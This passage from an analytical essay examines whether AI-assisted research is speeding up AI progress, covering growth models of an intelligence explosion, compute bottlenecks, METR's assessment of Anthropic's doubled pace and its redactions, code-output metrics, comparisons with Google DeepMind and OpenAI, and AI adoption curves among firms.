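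A feedback loop below the threshold can still raise the growth rate, but it can't keep raising it without more chips or people.

### Experiments need chips

AI research needs chips as well as labour, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas for training better models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much abundant AI labour would speed up their field. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

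One can include this in the equation by splitting research effort into labour and physical inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for technology in general and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development. If AI increases only the labour, the exponent a falls to 0.7 × a. In the table's first case, a falls from 0.6 to 0.42 and r from 1.2 to 0.84, so growth slows down instead of speeding up, even with just as many AI researchers.

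However, better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a given model, they can run twice as many tests of that size. If the number of experiments they can run rises in proportion to A, both inputs rise with A, and r goes back to 1.2. The value of r therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size or must experiment on models close to the largest in existence, which take as many chips as ever.

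In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, a measure called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. When σ is well above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips. When it is near 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. Their basic model suggested that labour and chips were strong substitutes, but σ fell to about 0 once they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Neither estimate is secure, because they had little data on companies' research computing and wages, but the gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on whether AI progress requires frontier-scale experiments.

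Eth and Davidson doubt that large experiments are essential. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, so small experiments can reveal a lot about large ones. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and tools.

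They concede that with a fixed stock of chips, ideas might become harder to find much faster than in the past, and this opposing point seems at least as strong. As chips became more plentiful, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at larger scales, where nobody had searched before. With a fixed stock, they would have to keep searching at scales they had already explored.

### How much faster researchers must work

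In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that AI would have to speed up individual researchers four to nine times at first, and more later, to double Anthropic's pace of progress. METR had estimated roughly a doubling.

Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each double twice a year, so effective compute, their product, doubles four times a year. Doubling that pace would require eight doublings a year. If training compute still supplied only two of them, algorithms would have to supply six, three times as many as before. If algorithms were already contributing twice as much as training compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

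Cotra then accounts for the chips needed to run experiments. She assumes that labour and chips matter equally, so research output is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays the same, quadrupling labour only doubles output, and making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The result is sensitive to the weight given to labour. If it were 0.7, as in research generally, an uplift of about 2.7 to 4.8 would be enough. Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues raise the requirement. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before, at the top of Cotra's range.

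An uplift of this size doubles the pace only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so research effort must also grow faster. Suppose a company's staff and its chips for experiments each used to double every year, which was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. For algorithms to keep improving at twice that rate, research output must double twice a year. Chips still double only once, so labour must double three times. Hiring supplies one of those doublings and AI must supply the other two, so the uplift has to quadruple every year to keep progress from slowing again.

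For this reason Cotra thinks the uplift after several months of faster progress must be higher than four to nine, perhaps about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is encouraging, but such self-reports are weak evidence. By an uplift of ten, she means the equivalent of each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. That is more than ten times as many staff would achieve, because they would get in each other's way.

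Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her own argument about using up ideas implies that the uplift would have to grow faster than the already very high rate needed to hold the pace steady.

### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement in AI immediately helped produce the next one. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work before the improvement can speed up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord calls the time needed to complete this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

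Each cycle improves AI by a finite amount, so AI could become infinitely capable by some date only by completing infinitely many cycles before then. The cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stayed finite. In a 1985 model, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the computers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no cycle can take less than a week, at most about 200 cycles fit into four years, and speed remains finite however large each improvement is.

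There is very likely to be a minimum time that each round of AI improvement takes, it seems. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing a better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the system, and rewriting them would soon stop yielding gains unless the model improved too.

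Eth and Davidson considered this problem in 2025. They argued that if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can use part of the gain to make its next model ten times larger in effective terms and the rest to train it in a third of the time. Repeating this would keep shortening training, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Their answer works for the early cycles, when training takes months and can be shortened a lot. It doesn't remove the minimum training time, and they don't suggest that training could become instantaneous.

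Suppose each cycle doubles A. The first cycle takes six months, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite at month 60. With the minimum, the cycles stop shrinking at month 50, after 17 doublings. A then doubles every month, which is exponential growth at six times the initial rate. By month 60, A has doubled 27 times.

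This return to an exponential assumes that every cycle improves AI by the same proportion. If that proportion kept rising, growth could remain faster than exponential, though still finite at every date. If each cycle added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord finds a constant proportion quite plausible, but this is an assumption about AI research that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

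The faster exponential would end too, because A cannot rise forever. Even the best possible algorithm can do only a limited amount with a given set of chips. Chips have physical limits, and some skills depend on data that computation cannot supply. As AI approaches whichever limit comes first, each cycle brings a smaller improvement and the curve flattens. On this account, the path has four parts: an exponential at the speed of human research, a period in which the growth rate climbs, a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and a plateau.

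Only the second of these is faster than exponential, and evidence gathered during it could mislead in both directions. Several years of rising growth rates would not show that the rates will keep rising. The later plateau is also little reassurance, because it could be many orders of magnitude above today's AI. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would not change the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year.

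### Objections from philosophy and economics

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a stronger claim than r being above 1, namely that growth will stay exponential or hyperbolic until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and finds that its best-known defenders don't provide it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, suggested that gains in intelligence lead to proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the first days of computing, when every easy idea was still available, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

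Thorstad is right about the example. His demand for extraordinary evidence is harder to assess, because growth has accelerated before. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. That pattern broke down in the twentieth century, so history supports both the possibility of such growth and Thorstad's warning against extrapolating from it.

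His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by spending far more on research. But b already measures this effect, and the chip example counts against his objection. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, even though ideas became much harder to find. Davidson's own estimates for hardware, which he says may be too high, are between 5 and 7.

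Thorstad also argues that physical limits will slow growth. Defenders accept this but see no reason to expect the limits to be just above human ability. Thorstad further argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power, citing chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. The growth equation avoids having to choose a scale for intelligence because it measures how much research a set of chips can do. As Ord acknowledges, though, such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which need not include any AI vastly more intelligent than a person.

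The remaining objection, about bottlenecks, is the most serious. Thorstad takes it from Philippe Aghion and other economists. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be experiments or tasks that only people can do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can perform, so efficiency gains alone soon stop mattering. In Aghion's example, cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth would raise the limit from ten to twenty. The bottleneck from human tasks therefore disappears if AI learns the remaining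 ones fast enough, but a shortage of chips would remain even after AI could do every task.

Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, replies to the economists by pointing out that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, although growth in computing power has not sped up. If chips were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour should have made hardly any difference.

If labour and chips have equal weight and σ is 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other, ten times as much labour raises research output by a factor of only 1.8, and unlimited labour by a factor of 2. That is hard to reconcile with Cotra's calculation, which requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. But if σ is 0.7, ten times the labour raises output by a factor of 2.4, which fits her range, and unlimited labour raises it by at most a factor of 5. Today's speed-up is therefore strong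 evidence against an immediate bottleneck, but almost no evidence against one that appears somewhat later.

### Davidson's three links

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's report implies about each. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of the three links, so one weak link can stop progress from accelerating.

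| Link | How far Davidson moved | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to research labour | Much stronger than he had thought | A moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful labour |
| Labour to total research effort | Stronger, but chips could still become a bottleneck | Progress roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in computing power |
| Research effort to capability | A little stronger | Some of the faster progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made gains easier to find |

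Accepting that progress sped up means raising the estimate of the first link, the third, or both. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup has less reason to revise the first link, but must then explain why the same research effort achieved more, which strengthens the case for the third.

He remains most uncertain about the second link. He worries that chips for experiments may later run short, and that many algorithmic advances may work only in ever larger training runs. In the second case, software progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for improvements. He counts METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against this.

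Davidson now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more inclined than before to expect an explosion in AI progress afterwards, and says it could still go either way. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters moved their dates to 2027 after the same report. Even if progress never accelerates by itself, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, which he doesn't think the world could handle.

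## Whether AI-assisted research has already raised the pace

The METR assessment that led forecasters to move their dates in November 2026 is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's pace doubled, but only for tasks with clear answers. How much AI contributed to the doubling and whether the pace is still rising are much less certain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of data it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though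 Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

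| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. The range in the second row is a better guide to the real uncertainty, and its lower end is only a slight speed-up.

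METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could bend the index upward only if its growth rate rose, and METR checked Anthropic's internal figures for such a rise. METR's data also show that the pace has held up in several models released after Claude Mythos Preview. This answers a doubt raised in the spring, when Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos was simply a larger kind of model, in which case Anthropic's later models would fall back to a slower pace.

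The attribution to AI is a much less certain judgement. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8. Interviews and surveys at Anthropic were consistent with that, but METR could not observe the same company working without AI.

The index started rising faster in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part, and Anthropic credited the gains in Mythos Preview to human research. If AI now supplies most of the acceleration, the total pace may have kept climbing as AI's contribution grew, which would be a sign of compounding. Or the pace may have stayed at about double throughout, with AI's contribution growing just as the earlier causes faded. That would be something of a coincidence, but the published scores are too noisy to exclude it.

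### A fast year after slow ones

Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 index points a year, while one company's models gain only 8 because it is short of chips or slow to adopt a new method. If that company then matches the industry's pace, its models will improve 1.9 times as fast as before, even though the best models are improving no faster.

Anthropic's recent speed-up may partly reflect catching up with other developers. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, attributes much of the publicly visible speed-up to this, and METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. The estimate also drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which is consistent with catching up. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models'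 abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make rivals' scores a poor comparison.

Catching up probably isn't the whole explanation. A company that was only catching up should slow to the industry's pace once it reached the front, but Anthropic's newest models have raised the estimate.

Even with a normal baseline, METR's comparison would be weak evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. It compares the average growth rates of two periods, which can reveal only one change of pace. Finding out whether the rate keeps rising requires at least a third period.

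### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR submitted about 100 pages and states that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions about risk unchanged, and a table describes the kinds of evidence that are missing. According to Zvi, the redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, on which the argument about whether progress can accelerate further depends heavily. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as more data arrived and is not confident in the conclusion.

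Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published far more detail about its own research.

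McCandlish's reason is a good one for withholding methods, but it is less convincing for headline figures such as the growth rate of computing power for experiments, because a rival would learn little from them about how to copy the gains. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal. There is no particular reason to think METR's staff were biased, but they relied on Anthropic's data and worked closely with two of its researchers, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations.

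Anthropic's other disclosures show how much wording can matter. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

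The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Because the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 can't be applied precisely.

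### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published several figures that seem more dramatic than a doubling. In informal polls, its staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

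Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports two test results from June 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test where the model rewrites training code to run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold with a May 2025 model to 52-fold with Mythos Preview. The second result measures the speed of the rewritten code, not the speed of Anthropic's research. The first is more relevant because vague tasks are closer to real work.

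In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research under human supervision in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the ratings are right, the company would move at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if people spent no time on the work Claude leads and everything else went at the old pace. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. That agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR: AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

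### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows the average contributor adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Lines of code are the most objective of Anthropic's measures but among the hardest to interpret, and the company warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase overall research output. He stresses that others at METR disagree. In his simplest model, researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

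Coding and other research work may not be so easy to trade off, since code is arguably useless without experiments and thought to go with it. Kwa therefore varied the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two. The result hardly changed, because σ also affects how large a coding speed-up is needed to explain the eightfold rise in code. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers who code faster will spend the time they save on other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce that rise, which frees a lot of time. If they are good substitutes, researchers will shift towards coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

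This robustness is partly luck, because σ has no effect on the result, to a first approximation, when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 is very close to that. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). The last two columns below apply Kwa's equations to that figure.

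| σ | Coding speed-up, 8 times the code | Researcher uplift | Coding speed-up, 45 times the code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12.2 |

The calculation that gave a stable result in the spring gives results from about 4 to 12 in the autumn. The two code figures use different baselines, but a roughly fivefold rise in code within a quarter is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that only doubled over a year, so much of the new code probably adds very little.

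AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an early METR experiment, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kwa corrects for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching an experiment run. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3 times in that work would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central guess for coding agents alone was about 2.5, which seems reasonable for the spring of 2026.

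Researcher uplift speeds up AI progress by less than the uplift itself, because progress also depends on compute, meaning the chips that researchers use for experiments. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests modelling the speed of software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that formula, with compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. Bigger training runs also contribute to better models, and AI labour doesn't speed those up directly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore estimates that a fourfold speed-up of all labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. At the time, its author thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, with a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering making overall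 progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

These conversions reconcile most of the numbers. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires an uplift somewhat above four, which is in line with the lower end of Cotra's calculation. That is more than Kwa inferred for the spring and much less than the staff's figure of twelve in October. If that figure were correct, software progress would be almost four times as fast, and overall progress would be near the top of METR's range or beyond it.

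### Chips, staff and spending

Greenblatt's formula also shows a gap in the case for AI as the main cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

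If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles the chips available for experiments, compared with what it would otherwise have had, software progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and chips 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, labour's part is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

Whether to count the chips separately depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI enabled its researchers to use them, it would have bought fewer without AI, so AI is indirectly responsible for much of the gain from chips too. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what happens next. A company with enough chips can start a thousand more copies of an AI in minutes, but getting more chips takes money and time. The larger the chips' share of the speed-up, the less the loop can strengthen itself through software alone.

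According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a similar conclusion. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. This fits METR's expectation. Before the assessment, METR would have been surprised by a clear acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and some input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

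One reply to Imas and Garicano is that AI labour is also an input that costs money. A company that runs thousands of coding agents spends more on computation, so its recorded inputs rise even if the agents produce all the extra progress. METR's finding on training compute also removes one large input from the list of possible causes, leaving experiments, data, staff and agents. Separating their effects would require the kind of figures that Anthropic redacted. On the public evidence, AI assistance is a substantial cause of the speed-up, but 80% looks too high if one counts only labour.

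### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

If AI assistance can double the pace at one company, it should also speed up others with similar tools. But Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational effort.

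Google DeepMind's report is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because the company could see its own unreleased models and had measured whether progress was speeding up. The report also weakens the case for inferring faster progress from the share of code that AI writes, since AI can write most of a company's code without changing its rate of progress.

The difference between the companies may come from the quality of their tools. *My picture of the present in AI* describes Google DeepMind's models as substantially worse than Anthropic's at coding, machine-learning research and long independent tasks, and guesses that they give a much smaller speed-up. If so, Google DeepMind's steady progress is what one would expect from a company at an earlier stage of the same process. But two companies are a small sample, and Google DeepMind's staff may have been using Anthropic's models.

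In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI could have contributed to the gains without raising the growth rate if it only offset the increasing difficulty of research. Its contribution could also have grown since October. For now, the October result is stronger evidence because it comes from a measured index rather than an interview.

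OpenAI measures how often AI succeeds at tasks its researchers delegate. The November update to *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

METR estimates time horizons from a curve of success rate against task length. If that curve falls as steeply for OpenAI's tasks as it typically does for METR's, the rise from 23% to 46% at a fixed task length means the 50% time horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months. That is one doubling every 4 months, close to METR's public trend. OpenAI's results therefore indicate fast exponential growth on real research tasks, but two data points can't show whether the doubling time is shrinking.

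### Naam's case for much slower progress

Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same company's data. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The usual conversion from capability-index scores to METR's time horizons gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind METR's trend between June and October.

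The level is easier to explain than the growth. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. If the companies' task lengths reflect their own researchers' speed, that difference explains most of the gap and leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 8. Messier tasks could plausibly explain the rest. Naam acknowledges the effect of expertise but puts it at up to tenfold.

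An AI with a short 80% horizon can still save researchers a lot of work, even if it fails more than half the time, as long as someone can recognise failure quickly. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task and needs ten minutes to check the result. The researcher saves an average of about 73 minutes per task at a 46% success rate, and about 31 minutes at 23%.

Slow growth would be a more serious problem for the view that progress is accelerating, but the 80% horizon is easily distorted by requests that nobody could fulfil because they are too ambiguous or depend on broken tools. If these make up 10% of the total, an AI has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's typical curve, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by more than half. If they make up 15%, the measured horizon is a fifth of the true one, and at 20% there is no measurable 80% horizon.

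Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for tool errors, and reports that his overall conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. But an adjustment that treats the share as fixed would miss changes in it. If the share rose from 10% to 15% over a few months, perhaps because researchers gave more careless instructions as the AI improved, the increase would cancel the effect of slightly more than one doubling in ability on the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to the share, which may be why the success rate on longer tasks doubled while the 80% horizon rose slowly.

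Researchers also give an AI the work they think it might manage, so as models improve, they hand over harder tasks of the same length. The success rate for two-hour tasks could then stay flat while ability rose quickly. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than researchers' own. But if researchers never hand over work that seems hopeless, their data will overstate what AI can do across the whole job.

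Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks that people can safely leave to an AI. His evidence that real-world ability grows slowly is much weaker, because it covers only four months and relies on the success level where bad requests distort the result most.

### One speed-up or a compounding one

However large it is, a one-time doubling of the pace leaves growth exponential. A speed-up that compounds should eventually look different in several ways.

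| Observation | If the pace rose once | If the speed-up compounds |
|---|---|---|
| New Anthropic models on the AECI | Stay near the line through the models since October 2025 | Move further and further above that line |
| Growth in successive, separate half-years | About the same | Higher each time |
| Researcher uplift | Rises while the pace of progress stays flat, or levels off | Rises, and the pace rises with it |
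| Chips and staff growing only at their old rates | Progress holds steady or falls back | Progress still speeds up |
| Other companies that acquire equally good AI | Speed up once | Keep speeding up as their AI improves |

The fourth row is the most direct test of the feedback loop, but it is the one companies are least likely to reveal, since they are all buying chips as fast as they can. A single company's index is more practical, as long as the company publishes scores for unreleased models and analyses them the same way each time.

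A few weak signs already point to compounding. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI's contribution as well short of a doubling, and by August its private estimate was just under 2, though the two statements may not describe exactly the same quantity. Adding newer models to the AECI raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate should have changed little if the pace had risen once and then stayed level, but the increase is well within the margin of error. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and says it may have given this too little weight.

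One year is too short to distinguish a constant speed-up from a compounding one. Anthropic would make the same total progress from October 2025 to October 2026 whether its pace was a constant 1.9 times the old one or climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.3 times. Even halfway through the year, when the two paths are furthest apart, they differ by only about five weeks of progress at the old pace, which ordinary variation between models could easily hide. If both trends continue for another year, the gap grows to nearly ten months. A repeat of METR's assessment in October 2027 would therefore have a good chance of telling them apart, but by then a compounding speed-up would have raised Anthropic's pace to about three times the old one.

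## Growth in users, spending and intensity of use

Even if AI companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, the rest of the world need not take them up any faster. "Adoption" also covers several quantities that grow at very different rates: the share of people or firms that use AI at all, how much each of them uses, and what they pay for it. Companies usually count use in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Spending depends on all of these at once:

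spending = number of users × tokens per user × price per token

If the number of users grows 30% in a year, and each uses five times as many tokens at half the price per token, spending rises 3.25-fold. Something like this has happened since late 2025. User numbers have grown more and more slowly, while spending grew faster than exponentially until spring 2026, when its growth slowed too.

### Why the growth rate of a share must fall

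A share can't pass 100%. If 20% of firms use AI, the number of users can double only twice more, with a little room to spare. Diffusion models describe how the slowdown happens. In the simplest, the logistic curve, people adopt a product because others already have it. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt independently, for example after seeing an advertisement:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

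F is the share that has adopted, p is the tendency to adopt independently, and q is the influence of existing users. When p is zero, the equation is again the logistic curve. Dividing the equation by F gives the proportional growth rate, (p/F + q)(1 − F), which falls from the start.

Values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year are typical of past consumer products. At these values, the share of the market that has adopted reaches 3.6% after one year, 8.5% after two, 15% after three and 23% after four. More people adopt each year than the year before, which many people would call acceleration, but the annual growth rate of total users falls from 138% to 77% and then 55%. The number of new users per year peaks after about six years, when a little under half the market has adopted.

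The growth rate of a share cannot rise in either model. If it rises in practice, the product or its market must have changed.

### Firms and workers

The longest regular record for firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, conducted among American businesses every two weeks. Fortune (2024) reported the survey's first results on AI, the Federal Reserve (2026) covers early 2025, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) has the most recent results. The 68% in the table comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

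| Period | Share of US firms using AI | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 to February 2024 | 3.7% to 5.4% | About 150% |
| February 2024 to June 2025 | 5.4% to about 9% | About 45% |
| Year to September 2025 | – | 68% |
| December 2025 to early May 2026, new question | Between 17% and 20% | At most about 50% |

Growth was fastest at the start, when a rise of less than two percentage points was a large percentage increase. It then slowed, picked up in 2025, and slowed again in 2026. Models of technology diffusion don't predict the 2025 pick-up, which better AI models or cheaper tools might explain, but it was small and brief. Saturation can't explain the slow growth of 2024, because growth on a logistic curve heading for 100% hardly slows while adoption is below 10%.

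The table has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its question. Until then it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which includes work such as marketing or accounting. Joined together, the two series show the share of firms using AI doubling in six months, from about 9% to 18%. At the previous year's growth rate it would have reached only about 12%, so most of the jump probably comes from the new wording.

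Firms' plans suggest that growth will remain moderate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and that forecast proved accurate. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen compares the 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI. In that survey, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, after the strongest quarterly growth in the series. A survey of senior leaders gave an even higher figure.

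Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. A corner shop and a bank each count as one firm, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The results also depend on who answers. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot will say yes in a household survey, while the person who answers for the firm may not know about it or may not think it counts.

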